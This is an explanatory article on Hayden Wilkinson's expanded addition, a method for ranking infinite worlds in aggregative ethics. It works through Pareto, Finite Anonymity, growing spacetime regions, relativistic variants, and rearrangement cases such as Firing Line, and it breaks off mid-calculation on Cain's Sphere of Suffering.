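# Expanded addition: Hayden Wilkinson's method for ranking infinite worlds

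## Why ordinary totals cannot rank infinite worlds

Expanded addition is a method in moral philosophy for judging which of two infinite worlds is better. An infinite world is a possible world that contains infinitely many instances of value or disvalue, such as happy or painful lives. Hayden Wilkinson proposed the method in *Infinite aggregation* (2020) for moral theories that compare outcomes by adding up the good and bad in them. Those theories work when the sums are finite. For infinite worlds, expanded addition replaces the single total with a series of sums over larger and larger regions of space and time.

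### One life or five

Suppose you can save one person from death, or five others, but not all six. Whichever you choose, infinitely many people elsewhere in the universe go on living good lives. Wilkinson writes 1 for a person who enjoys the rest of their life and 0 for a person who dies now. W1 is the world in which you save the one, and W5 is the world in which you save the five.

| | pa | pb | pc | pd | pe | pf | pg | ph | … |
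|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| W5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

W5 looks plainly better, but each row contains infinitely many 1s, so both totals are infinite and neither is greater. Georg Cantor's transfinite numbers do not help, because both rows have the same transfinite total. If the universe also contains infinitely many bad lives, the total is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value.

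Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, used the term "infinitarian paralysis" for the problem that no act makes the world better or worse, because the total is infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of good, which leaves an infinite total unchanged. Bostrom points out that, by this reasoning, it would not matter whether someone caused another holocaust or prevented one. A richer number system might distinguish some of these totals, and *Evaluating the Infinite* tries this with the hyperreals, which include many different infinite sizes. Wilkinson's method instead keeps to ordinary numbers and changes what one adds up.

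The problem is most obvious for utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total good they produce, but it also affects other views. Someone who believes in rights, binding promises and special duties to family may still hold that, among strangers to whom nobody owes anything in particular, one should save the five because more good comes of it. Wilkinson calls such views minimally aggregative, meaning that promoting value impartially carries some weight and is decisive when other considerations are absent. In an infinite world, the claim that more good comes of saving the five is false, because W5 does not contain a greater total.

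Our own world may be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) explain in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the inflationary theory of the early universe implies infinitely many regions beyond the one we can observe, and that on at least some versions of the standard flat-lambda model, the universe lasts forever and random fluctuations keep producing life. Neither picture is certain, but a theory that ranks acts by expected total value has a problem if an infinite world has any probability above zero.

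### Locations and two principles

If totals cannot rank worlds, one can instead look at local value, the amount of value at each location. A location is whatever one assigns value to when comparing worlds, here either a person or a position in space and time. In W1, the local value is 1 at pa and 0 at pb, which Wilkinson writes as V1(pa) = 1 and V1(pb) = 0. These numbers need no natural zero or unit, as long as one can compare the sizes of the differences between them.

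Two principles about local values seem hard to give up. The first is Pareto: a world at least as good at every location, and better at some, is better. Compare

2, 1, 1, 1, 1, …  
1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

where each column is one location. Both totals are infinite, but by Pareto the upper world is better. Pareto alone does not settle the rescue, because pa does worse in W5.

Finite Anonymity is the second: swapping the values of finitely many locations leaves a world equally good. By this principle

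1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …  
0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

are equally good, since it makes no moral difference which of the first two locations has the 1. The principle rules out one popular way of taming infinite sums, which is to discount value according to its distance from the person choosing. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the upper row here scores 3/4 and the lower row 1/2. The totals are finite, but only because nearer people count for more.

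The principle has to be restricted to finitely many swaps, because allowing every infinite reshuffle would contradict Pareto. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … each contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so reshuffling infinitely many values can turn one into the other. But the second row is better by Pareto, since its first value is higher and the rest are the same.

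Together the two principles do settle the rescue. Swap the values of pa and pb in W1, and the result is a world just as good as W1 in which pb alone survives among the six. W5 is better than that world for four people and worse for nobody, so W5 is better than W1. But the argument depends on every life at stake counting for the same amount. Suppose one act gives 3 units to one person and another gives 2 units to each of two others:

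3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …  
0, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, …

No amount of swapping makes either row at least as good as the other at every location. To rank these one has to add.

But one must first know which location in one world corresponds to which in the other. For persons, Wilkinson proposes using whatever theory of personal identity is correct, so the facts that make you the same person as your past self would also make you the same person across two possible outcomes. Positions raise a different problem, since points of empty space have no labels. Wilkinson's answer is that nobody can change the past, so any two outcomes open to you share a history. Runnymede in 1215, where Magna Carta was sealed, is therefore the same position in both. Distances in space and time from four past events are then enough to identify any future position. For example, the point one metre in front of you, one second from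 now, is the same point whatever you do next. Worlds with no common history cannot be matched this way, but nobody ever has to choose between them.

### Subtract first, then add

With locations matched, the natural repair is to reverse the order of work. Instead of totalling each world and comparing the totals, take the difference at each location and total the differences. Tarsney and Wilkinson call this principle Sum of Differences. A world Wi is better than a world Wj if

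Σ (Vi(l) − Vj(l)) > 0, summing over every location l,

provided the sum has the same value in whatever order one adds the terms. A sum that grows to plus infinity in every order also qualifies. If the sum is exactly 0, the worlds are equally good, and a location missing from one world counts as 0 there.

For the rescue, subtracting W1 from W5 gives −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, followed by endless zeros. The sum is +4, so W5 is better. In the case of 3 units against 2 and 2, the sum is +1 in favour of the pair. The infinitely many lives that neither act affects cancel out.

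Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, derived essentially this rule from four premises. Three are mild: betterness is transitive, worlds with finite totals rank by those totals, and a world with at least as much value at every location is at least as good. The derivation depends mainly on the fourth, which they call Zero Independence. Under this premise, adding the same values, location by location, to both worlds never changes their ranking. Subtracting W1 from both worlds in the rescue case therefore preserves their ranking and leaves a row of differences with a total of 4 and a row of zeros, which ordinary addition can rank.

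One can reject the fourth premise. Hamkins and Montero argued that two worlds with the same pattern of value are equally good. Their example is a football team of infinitely many players whose talents run …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If training raises every player's talent by one unit, the pattern stays the same but shifts by one place, so they concluded that the training achieves nothing. Lauwers and Vallentyne reply that if the player at every position has improved, the team has improved, and that the differences are what matter for anyone who starts from addition. They address this argument only to readers who already accept addition in finite cases, and for those readers it seems right.

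Sum of Differences has a limit that no defence of its premises removes. Put all the gains in one pile and all the losses in another. If at least one pile is finite, a verdict follows. If both are infinite, the answer depends on the order of adding. Lauwers and Vallentyne give the differences

+1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, …

whose running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and so on upward without end. The same infinite stock of +1s and −1s can also be listed as −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, …, and then the running totals sink without end. Nothing about a collection of people makes one list the correct one.

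If Sum of Differences were a complete account of when one world is better than another, two such worlds would be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The difference between incomparability and a tie matters for choice. If two worlds are tied, adding one unit to the first makes it better. But if one unit is added to the first term of the list above, giving +2, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, …, Sum of Differences still does not rank the worlds.

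Some of these cases do not look hard at all. Bostrom describes an immortal whose days could go in either of two ways:

3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, …  
4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, …

The differences are −1, +2, −1, +2, …, with infinitely many of each sign, so Sum of Differences cannot rank the two lives. But the upper life averages 2.5 units a day and the lower one 2, and from the fourth day on, the immortal's running total is always higher in the upper life. These comparisons depend on the order of the days. Rules that add value over growing regions are meant to use such order systematically, and philosophers call the family of views built on them expansionism.

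### Why no usable rule ranks everything

A ranking is complete if, for any two worlds, it places one above the other or ranks them equally. Ideally, a ranking would be complete and transitive and satisfy both Pareto and Finite Anonymity. In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that such rankings exist. His proof starts with the partial ranking that Pareto and Finite Anonymity together determine, then extends it to all the remaining pairs. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees a selection exists without providing a way to make it.

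Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, explained this reliance by showing that any ranking of the ideal kind gives rise to a non-measurable set, a set of numbers too irregular to be assigned a length consistently. Together with an earlier result in set theory, this implies that no ranking definable by a formula can be proved to have all four properties, even with the axiom of choice. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, and the obstacle remains even when every local value is either 0 or 1. Lauwers adds that although such a ranking can be proved to exist, nobody will ever find one.

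In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen identify an error in the paper's first theorem, according to which almost all pairs of worlds have no strict ranking. The theorems about definability still hold. They treat successive generations as the locations, but Wilkinson notes that the result also applies to persons and positions.

At least one of these requirements must therefore be given up. A ranking that exists but that nobody can write down is useless as a moral criterion. Without transitivity, a chain of improvements could lead to a worse world. Without Pareto, helping some and harming none might be no improvement, and without Finite Anonymity, it could matter which of two strangers receives a benefit. Wilkinson instead gives up completeness and requires only that a ranking be minimally complete, meaning that it ranks the options in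 every choice that real agents will face. It may leave gaps between worlds with no shared history, or between worlds that philosophers contrive as problem cases.

This weaker standard is sensible, but as Wilkinson concedes, nobody could prove that a ranking is minimally complete, since that would require knowing every decision anyone will ever make. A single realistic case without a verdict is enough to show that a ranking falls short.

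### Vallentyne and Kagan's growing regions

Expanded addition descends from SBI3, short for "Strengthened Basic Idea 3", a rule that the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan published in 1997. The rule applies to two worlds with the same locations. It starts with any bounded region, which Wilkinson reads as one containing only finitely many locations with non-zero value. The region then grows repeatedly by a band of constant width all the way round its edge, a process called a bounded uniform expansion. One world is better than the other if, whatever the starting region, its sum inside the region eventually becomes greater and stays greater after every further expansion.

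The rule can rank the immortal's possible lives even if they have no first day. Let the differences be −1 on odd days and +2 on even days, forever in both directions. If we start with day 1 and add one day at each end at every stage, the sums are −1, 3, 1, 5, 3, 7 and so on, staying above zero from the second stage. Starting with day 2 gives 2, 0, 4, 2, 6 and so on, staying above zero from the third. The sums eventually stay above zero from every other starting stretch too, so the life that averages 2.5 is better. Because each added band must be uniform, nobody can choose to add the convenient days first.

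Wilkinson objects that the rule does not specify what the locations are, or which arrangement of them the regions should follow. It would allow us to line up everyone in the universe by height and expand outward from 170 centimetres. In an infinite universe of the kind physicists describe, infinitely many people are between 169 and 171 centimetres tall, so the first region would already have an infinite or undefined sum. Alphabetical order fails in the same way, because infinitely many people are named Xavier. Regions of space and time work better, since only a finite amount of something like pleasure can physically fit into a finite region. This is a reason to add value in an order set by regions of space and time, but it does not settle whether the locations themselves should be persons or positions, and Pareto applied to persons can conflict with Pareto applied to positions.

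## How expanded addition compares two worlds

### Balls around a starting point

SE1, Wilkinson's first rule, keeps the growing regions of SBI3 but draws them in space and time. To compare W1 with W2, choose a starting point P, which is a place at a moment. Draw a ball of radius r around P, containing every location within distance r. At each location inside the ball, subtract the value in W2 from the value in W1, and add the results. This gives the cumulative sum:

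S(r) = Σ (V1(x) − V2(x)), summing over every location x within distance r of P.

The comparison depends on how S(r) behaves as r grows. W1 is better than W2 if, for every starting point P, there is a radius beyond which S(r) stays above 0. The worlds are equally good if, for every P, there is a radius beyond which S(r) stays at 0.

Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2022), illustrates the rule with an example from Vallentyne and Kagan. In one world, happy lives occur only at time 0, one at every whole-number position along an endless line. In the other, they occur at all of those positions at times 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, but not at time 0. Each world has infinitely many lives that the other lacks, so Sum of Differences cannot rank them. Expanded addition counts the lives inside balls of increasing radius, here centred on position 0 at time 0. Within radius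 1, the first world has 3 lives and the second has 1. Within radius 2 the count is 5 against 4, within radius 3 it is 7 against 11, and within radius 10 it is 21 against 148. The second world's count stays higher from then on because it grows roughly with the square of the radius. Its count also becomes and stays higher around any other starting point, although this may take a larger radius, so the rule ranks the second world as better.

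Requiring the same result from every starting point removes the need to pick a centre of the universe. Toby Ord accepts in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) that the hyperreal method needs such a centre when value is spread through space. When streams of value have a first moment, one can add forward from it and check which stream takes a permanent lead. Economists call this test the overtaking criterion. SE1 extends it to worlds with no natural beginning.

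Besides placing the regions in space and time, Wilkinson made three main changes to SBI3. The regions grow from single points, so each one is a ball rather than an irregular shape. SE1 also has a condition for equality, whereas SBI3 had one only for betterness. Finally, SE1 measures distance geometrically, by d² = Δx² + Δt², where Δx is the distance in space between two locations and Δt is the distance in time. Metres and seconds are different units, so the formula needs a conversion rate. The 2022 paper uses the speed of light, so that a year counts the same as a light-year.

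After scaling the units, one could also define distance by dᵖ = Δxᵖ + Δtᵖ with any positive exponent p. Wilkinson chooses 2 because it is the only exponent for which rotating a spacetime diagram leaves all distances unchanged. He adds that every other exponent would give the same verdicts in the test cases, but the exponent matters in the first of them.

### Christmas and Public Holiday

The Consistent family celebrates Christmas at home every year, forever, and each Christmas produces one unit of value. One generation can move the family to a new house, where all later Christmases will happen at the same times and with the same joy. Compared with staying, moving makes a difference of −1 at the old house and +1 at the new house every year after the move. Intuitively, the two worlds are equally good.

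Suppose the houses are one unit apart, and we measure distance from the old house one year before the first affected Christmas. The nth −1 is at distance n, but the matching +1 is slightly further away, at √(n² + 1).

| Christmas | Distance of the −1 | Distance of the +1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.162 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.050 | 0.050 |

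The cumulative sum is −1 while r is inside one of these gaps, and 0 otherwise. It switches between the two forever, so neither world stays ahead and the sum never settles at 0. From the new house it switches between +1 and 0, and from halfway between the houses it is always 0. SE1 therefore does not rank the two worlds, even if the family moves by only a millimetre. Wilkinson considers using the sum from the halfway point to rank them, since neither world stays ahead from any starting point, but finds that the resulting ranking would be intransitive.

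In Public Holiday, a queen founds a yearly festival that will continue forever. She can choose between two dates half a year apart. Each festival is worth 1, except that choosing the later date makes the very first one slightly better, worth 1.01. Subtracting the earlier-date world from the later-date world leaves these differences, half a year apart:

−1, +1.01, −1, +1, −1, +1, …

The cumulative sum is −1, then 0.01, and then alternates between −0.99 and 0.01. Again SE1 does not rank the two worlds, because the later-date world is ahead by a hundredth of a festival for half of every year.

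### From the lead to the area

One remedy would be to compare how long each world spends in the lead as the radius grows. That does not help in Public Holiday, where both worlds lead over infinitely many half-years. But the earlier date leads by 0.99 and the later date by only 0.01, and it seems reasonable for a lead to count in proportion to its size. Wilkinson therefore multiplies the size of each lead by its length, which gives the area under the graph of the cumulative sum. Up to radius R, this area is

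A(R) = ∫ S(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = R.

Under SE2, the final rule, W1 is better than W2 if A(R) goes to plus infinity from every starting point. The worlds are equally good if A(R) stays between some upper and lower bound from every starting point.

The same area can be written without an integral. A difference v at distance d joins the cumulative sum when the radius reaches d and remains in it from then on, so by radius R it has contributed v × (R − d). Hence

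A(R) = Σ (R − d(x)) × (V1(x) − V2(x)), summing over every location x within distance R of P,

where d(x) is the distance from P to x. In the choice between saving one person and saving five, the differences add up to +4. Once the ball contains all six people, the area grows by 4 for each further unit of radius, so saving the five is better.

The weight R − d is lower for more distant locations, but the relative difference shrinks as the ball grows. For locations at distances 1 and 5, the weights are 9 and 5 when R is 10, and 999 and 995 when R is 1,000. Swapping the values of two locations changes the area by at most a fixed amount, so the worlds remain equally good and SE2 satisfies Finite Anonymity. SE2 also satisfies Pareto over positions, because if W1 is better at one position and worse at none, the cumulative sum eventually stays at or above some positive number and the area grows without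 bound.

SE2 is transitive because areas add. For any starting point and radius, the area for W1 against W3 is the area for W1 against W2 plus the area for W2 against W3. If both go to plus infinity, so does their total. If one goes to plus infinity and the other stays bounded, the total still goes to plus infinity. If both stay bounded, so does the total.

Wilkinson's main formula for SE2 differs slightly from the integral, which appears in a footnote and is the safer version. The main formula adds up the area in separate steps and requires the sum to diverge "unconditionally". In the usual sense, this means that the sum diverges whatever order its terms are added in, as Goodman and Lederman (2024) explain in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. Public Holiday would fail that test because it has infinitely many positive steps and infinitely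 many negative ones. The integral adds the steps in order of distance, which is the order the method is meant to use.

### What a delay costs

To apply SE2 to Public Holiday, start at the site of the festival, one year before the earlier date first comes round.

| Radius in years | Cumulative sum | Area at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.01 | −0.495 |
| 2 to 2.5 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
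| 2.5 to 3 | 0.01 | −0.985 |
| 3 to 3.5 | −0.99 | −1.48 |
| 3.5 to 4 | 0.01 | −1.475 |

From the second year on, the area falls by 0.49 a year. It goes to minus infinity from every starting point, so the earlier date is better. Under SE2, a half-year delay in effect counts as losing half a festival. A first-year bonus of 0.5 would make the two dates equally good, and a bonus of 0.6 would make the later date better.

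This may seem strange, since the kingdom gets an endless series of festivals either way. In defence, Wilkinson first considers a delay of a full year. The delayed festivals then fall on the same dates as the original ones, except that the first is missing, and the only other change is the bonus of 0.01, so the world is clearly worse. Wilkinson argues that it makes sense for a shorter delay to make the world worse too.

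In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord makes a more general version of the first step. Delaying the stream of value 1, 2, 3, … by one period, with nothing in the gap, gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and so does subtracting 1 from every period of the original stream. Pareto over times requires the new stream to rank lower, and the stream is the same whether it came from a delay or a loss. So anyone who accepts Pareto over times must accept that some delays make things worse.

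Pareto does not settle the half-year case directly, because neither world is at least as good as the other at every time. But suppose that, without the bonus, a half-year delay made the world no worse. A second half-year delay has the same pattern, only later, so it should make the world no worse either. By transitivity, a full year's delay would then make the world no worse, which is false. A half-year delay must therefore make the world worse or leave the two worlds incomparable, and SE2 ranks the delayed world as worse. Someone can still reject this conclusion by matching the festivals in order, the first with the first and the second with the second, but this means giving up dates as the basis of comparison.

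### Two claims that do not hold

SE2 gives no verdict on the two Christmas worlds. Wilkinson says it makes them equally good because the gaps shrink fast enough to have a finite total, but the total is infinite. The nth gap is √(n² + 1) − n, which is close to 1/(2n) when n is large, and the sum of 1/(2n) over all n is infinite. The total grows very slowly, reaching only about 7.1 after a million Christmases. The area therefore goes to minus infinity starting from the old house and to plus infinity starting from the new one. The total is still infinite if the move is shorter, because the gaps are close to s²/(2n) when the houses are s units apart. Letting the halfway point decide unless another starting point gives a contrary result would not help either, because the two houses give opposite results under SE2.

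Still, SE2 fails in Christmas only when everything else balances exactly. Suppose moving also gives one person a small one-off benefit b. This adds roughly b × R to the area from every starting point, while the contribution of the gaps grows only with the logarithm of R. However small b is, the benefit eventually outweighs the gaps, so SE2 ranks moving above staying. If the person instead suffers a small one-off loss, SE2 ranks staying above moving. SE1 would still not rank the two options in either case.

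A different formula for distance would remove this failure too. With exponent p, the gaps are close to 1/(p × nᵖ⁻¹), and their total is finite whenever p is greater than 2. When p is 3, the gaps seen from the old house add up to about 0.47, and SE2 ranks the worlds as equally good. Amanda Askell's proposal to expand cubes instead of balls also works, because once a cube is wide enough to include both houses, each year's −1 and +1 enter it together. Wilkinson objects that this proposal is somewhat arbitrary and points out that cubes alone do not solve Public Holiday. Cubes combined with SE2 would give the intended verdicts in both cases.

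Using cubes instead of balls gives up rotational symmetry. A ball looks the same from every direction, but a cube has faces, and someone has to choose which way they point. If we measure distance within space in the ordinary way and change only how space combines with time, the regions still look the same in every spatial direction. They lack symmetry only under rotations that mix time and space, and it is hard to see why ethics should need that.

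SE2 can disagree with SE1 when the differences shrink, although Wilkinson also says that SE2 implies SE1 and so gives all the same verdicts and more. Suppose the differences are 1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, one per year. The cumulative sum is 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which is always positive, so by SE1 the first world is better. But the area never exceeds 2, so by SE2 the worlds are equally good. SE2's verdict is more sensible, since the differences add up to 0 in any order and Sum of Differences also ranks the worlds as equal.

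But SE2 does not always match ordinary addition. The differences 1, −1/2, −1/6, −1/12, … also add up to 0, but their cumulative sums are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and the area under these is infinite. Both SE1 and SE2 therefore rank the first world higher. If all differences are whole multiples of some smallest unit, neither problem arises, because a cumulative sum that stays positive must stay at or above that unit. SE2 then gives every verdict that SE1 gives.

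The 2022 paper corrects neither claim. It restates SE2 unchanged in one footnote and relies on it in another.

### Moving observers

SE1 and SE2 both assume that the distance between two events is fixed. Physics does not support this assumption when the distance combines space and time. Suppose a civilisation on the planet Erid will last forever, with one happy life beginning every year. A visiting spacecraft would disturb the planet slightly and leave it drifting at a constant speed, without affecting anyone's life. To make the effect easy to see, suppose the speed is a tenth of the speed of light, and ignore relativity for now. Within 1,000 units of the point where the two paths separate, the undisturbed planet has 1,000 births. The drifting planet has only 995, because each of its births is further away in space. The gap keeps growing as the radius increases, so by SE1 the visit makes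 the world worse.

But motion is relative, so observers on the drifting planet can regard themselves as at rest, and by their measurements the count is 1,000 to 995 in their favour. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion also disagree about durations and about which events are simultaneous. Wilkinson considers making the ranking relative to the speed of the person judging, but rejects this as absurd because one could then make an outcome better by speeding up. If observers at every speed had to reach the same result, SE1 would yield no verdict on Erid.

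Wilkinson responds by replacing geometric distance with the spacetime interval, a quantity on which all observers agree:

s² = Δx² − Δt², with time in years and distance in light-years.

A region now contains every event for which the absolute value of s² is at most r. These regions stretch to infinity along the paths of light rays, which creates a new difficulty because a single region can contain infinitely many valuable events. Frank Arntzenius discussed this approach earlier, and Wilkinson added the idea of starting from points in the past of the person choosing. That person can only affect events that a signal from them could reach at or below the speed of light. A region drawn from a point in their past overlaps this part of the universe in only a finite volume, which can hold only a finite amount of value.

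The new rule, Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism (RSE), also drops the requirement of unanimity. One world is better if it has a lasting lead from at least one starting point and the other world has a lasting lead from none. Two worlds are equal if the sum settles at 0 from at least one starting point and neither world has a lasting lead from any. Wilkinson concedes that RSE as stated can be intransitive and suggests repairing it along the lines of SE2. For curved spacetime, where gravity distorts distances, he replaces the interval with its general-relativistic counterpart and conjectures that the rule will work in most realistic cases.

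Wilkinson's own example shows a problem with RSE. An agent can send an endless series of valuable events off to the right or an identical series off to the left. The kth event is k light-years away and k years in the future. If the starting point is the agent's position two years ago, the size of s² is 4k + 4 on both sides, so the sum is always 0 and the worlds seem equal. Moving the starting point one light-year to the right changes the size of s² to 6k + 3 for events on the right and 2k + 3 for those on the left. The region with r = 63 then contains 10 events on the right and 30 on the left, and the left's lead keeps growing as r increases. Moving the starting point one light-year to the left instead gives the right the same growing lead.

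Wilkinson says in a footnote that off-centre starting points cause only shorter and shorter departures from 0, which SE2 can handle. But the leads in this example are permanent and growing, so RSE does not rank the two worlds, and comparing areas would not change that. Erid has the same problem under special relativity, because some starting points give the undisturbed planet a lasting lead and others give one to the drifting planet. The new regions solve the disagreement between observers, but the choice of starting point now causes a similar one.

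## Rearrangement cases and the choice between persons and places

### The same dancers in a different order

Expanded addition compares worlds position by position, so moving people around can change its ranking even when nobody's welfare changes. Wilkinson illustrates this with a case called The Shuffle. Infinitely many people have come to a line-dancing event, and the host chooses between two dances. Each place in the line is either pleasant, worth 1 to the person dancing there, or strenuous, worth 0. The dances differ both in which places are pleasant and in where each dancer stands:

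| Place in line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
| First dance: value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second dance: dancer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 5 | … |
| Second dance: value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

Odd-numbered dancers get 1 in both dances and even-numbered dancers get 0, so by Pareto over persons the dances are equally good. But places 3, 7, 11 and so on are better in the first dance and no place is worse in it, so by Pareto over positions the first dance is better. Expanded addition also ranks the first dance higher, since the first 100 places contain 50 units of value in the first dance and 25 in the second.

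This looks worse if the second dance also gives every dancer an extra 0.1. Every dancer is then better off in the second dance, but each run of four places there contains only 1.4 units, compared with 2 in the first. Expanded addition still ranks the first dance higher, and a host who followed it could not justify the choice to anyone. Wilkinson accepts that, on this view, making some people better off and nobody worse off can make the world worse.

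In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) argues that conflicts of this kind refute expansionism. Her example is an infinite archipelago with four people on each island. In a balmy climate, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable, while in a blustery climate one is happy and three are miserable. The same people exist in both worlds but live on different islands. Everyone who is happy in the balmy world is also happy in the blustery one, and infinitely many others are happy only in the blustery one. Expansionism still ranks the balmy world higher. Askell objects that ethics is about the wellbeing of people and is "not particularly concerned with the pattern of utility across spacetime".

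### Firing Line

Wilkinson's defence is that Pareto over persons has a worse consequence. In Firing Line, infinitely many people stand in a line, and you decide whether a firing squad kills every second person or every fifth. Each survivor has a life worth 1. Of the first ten people, 5 survive if the squad kills every second person and 8 if it kills every fifth. Expanded addition ranks killing every fifth person as better, and most people would surely agree.

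Pareto over persons does not rank the outcomes directly, because each is better for some people. Persons 5, 15, 25 and so on (group A) survive only if the squad kills every second person. Persons 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on (group B) survive only if it kills every fifth. Everyone else has the same fate either way.

Wilkinson adapts an argument from Askell to show that, given Pareto over persons, the two outcomes are incomparable. Besides transitivity, it needs two assumptions:

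- A ranking depends on what worlds are like, and not on which particular individuals are in them. If two pairs of worlds differ only in who plays which part, they have the same ranking.
- People could have stood in different places, and differed in other ways, while remaining the same people.

Split group A into two infinite halves, A1 and A2. Now rearrange the line, putting A1 in the places that B had, and A2 together with all of B in the places that A had. Everyone fits, because the members of any two such infinite groups can pair off one to one. The squad again kills every second person or every fifth, which gives four worlds:

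| World | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: original line, every second person dies | live | live | die |
| Fifth: original line, every fifth person dies | die | die | live |
| New Second: rearranged line, every second person dies | die | live | live |
| New Fifth: rearranged line, every fifth person dies | live | die | die |

Suppose Fifth is at least as good as Second. Second is better than New Fifth by Pareto over persons, because A2 live only in Second and everyone else fares the same in both. The new pair looks exactly like the old one, so under our supposition New Fifth is at least as good as New Second. New Second is in turn better than Fifth, again by Pareto over persons. Fifth would then be better than itself, so Fifth is not at least as good as Second.

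We can also swap the roles of A and B, putting half of B in A's places and the rest of B, together with all of A, in B's places. The same reasoning then shows that Second is not at least as good as Fifth. The two worlds are therefore incomparable.

Expanded addition avoids the cycle by ranking Fifth above New Second, because 8 people in every 10 survive in Fifth and only 5 in every 10 do in New Second. It does so even though everyone who survives in Fifth also survives in New Second, and the people in A2 survive only in New Second.

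The incomparability is hard to confine to a few cases. Killing every 99th person is also incomparable with killing every second, but killing every hundredth is better than killing every second, since anyone who dies in the first case also dies in the second. It is strange that such a small difference determines whether two options can be compared. Askell also extends the argument to worlds that have no people in common, so applying Pareto only when the same people exist does not avoid the problem. Wilkinson points out that we face roughly the same situation whenever we affect infinitely many future people and benefit some rather than others.

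One could reject the second assumption. Some philosophers hold, for example, that nobody could have had different parents. But if the people in Firing Line are otherwise alike, the rearrangement only requires them to stand elsewhere in the line, and anyone who uses The Shuffle as an objection already assumes that dancers can stand in different places.

Askell accepts the incomparability because she thinks giving up Pareto, transitivity or either assumption would be worse. She acknowledges that it causes serious problems for theories of right action, including those that do not judge acts only by their outcomes. The argument shows that someone who keeps Pareto over persons must accept a moral theory that cannot rank the two options, which seems a serious drawback in a theory meant to guide choices. It does not itself show that killing every fifth person is better.

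### Impartiality and the size of infinite groups

A ranking that depends on where value occurs may also seem to violate impartiality. Wilkinson replies that expanded addition keeps Finite Anonymity, so it gives no special weight to nearby people. Only infinite rearrangements can change the ranking, and Pareto already requires that some of them do.

Impartiality normally means that it does not matter who benefits, as long as the number of beneficiaries is the same. For infinite groups, "the same number" can mean several things. By cardinality, two groups are the same size if their members can be paired one to one, so there are as many survivors whether the squad kills every second person or every fifth. By containment, a group is larger if it includes everyone in the other group plus others. Containment gives no verdict in Firing Line, because each outcome has survivors who die in the other.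 By density, a group is larger if its members occur more often along some order. Four fifths of the line survive if the squad kills every fifth person, and half survive if it kills every second, so density supports the intuitive verdict.

But density requires an order, and people have no natural one. Wilkinson concedes that it would be a little strange for a set of people to change size when its members move, and prefers to measure sets of positions. This answer will satisfy only those who already think positions are what count. In The Shuffle, the happy dancers are the same people in both dances, so there cannot be more of them in one dance than in the other.

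Goodman and Lederman argue that Finite Anonymity does not capture all of impartiality, because it permits rankings that depend on order. They adopt a different condition, Permutation Invariance, which says that reassigning welfare among people in the same way in both worlds does not change the ranking. Expanded addition fails this condition in Firing Line. If we pair each member of A with a member of B and swap the fates of each pair in both worlds, each world turns into the other. Permutation Invariance then implies that if killing every fifth person is better than killing every second, killing every second is also better than killing every fifth, which is a contradiction.

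Goodman and Lederman also prove that when every life is worth either 0 or 1, no ranking that satisfies both Permutation Invariance and Pareto over persons can compare any pair of worlds that Sum of Differences leaves unranked. This includes the pair in Firing Line, where infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. The same limit holds when each world has finitely many different levels of welfare, given the further axiom that mixing two worlds, person by person, with a third in the same proportions must preserve their ranking. That axiom is open to dispute because it excludes some egalitarian views, but the result for Firing Line does not depend on it.

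### The Sphere of Suffering

Persons and positions can conflict even when nobody moves. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, imagines immortal people at fixed places throughout an infinite universe. One act creates a sphere in which everyone suffers, while everyone outside it is happy. The other creates a sphere in which everyone is happy, while everyone outside it suffers. Either sphere's diameter grows by one foot a year, so it eventually reaches everyone. After the first act, each person is happy for at most a finite time and then suffers forever, whereas after the second, each person suffers for at most a finite time and is then happy forever.

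Cain concludes that the second act is clearly better. He was arguing against an early rule of Peter Vallentyne's that compares the value produced up to each moment. That rule recommends the first act, because at any moment only finitely many people are inside the sphere and infinitely many are outside.

Wilkinson's 2020 paper cites Cain without working out what expanded addition implies for the sphere. The calculation is simplest for people spaced evenly along a line, each producing 1 unit of value a year when happy and −1 when suffering. On a diagram with space running across and time running upwards, a zone that spreads in both directions at speed v forms a wedge. Each edge of the wedge makes an angle of arctan(v) with the time axis. A large ball around the zone's origin covers a half-circle of the future, which is an angle of π, and the wedge takes up 2 arctan(v) of it. The share of the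 region inside the zone is therefore

2 arctan(v) / π.

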